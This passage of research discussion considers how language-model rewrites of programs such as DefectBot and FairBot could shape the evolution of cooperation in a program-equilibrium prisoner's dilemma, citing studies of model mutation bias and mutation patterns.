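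None of these experiments involves mutated programs that read each other's code and compete in a prisoner's dilemma. The results of such an experiment would depend heavily on what kind of changes the model makes. The prompts in *Beyond Static Evaluation* range from instructions to adjust numbers to instructions to design a completely different algorithm. Adjusting numbers is unlikely to turn DefectBot into a conditional cooperator, but a complete rewrite could do so in one step. García and Traulsen's comparison of mutation patterns suggests that such large changes would help cooperation recover.

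A model might also favour certain programs whatever program it starts from. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) tests this by having models rewrite programs many times without selection, to see whether the code becomes more varied or converges on a few forms. It compares the programs' structure, not their behaviour. Predicting how a population would evolve would also require knowing how often a model's rewrites turn FairBot into CooperateBot and DefectBot into FairBot. In the earlier calculations, the balance between these two rates largely determined how long defection lasted.
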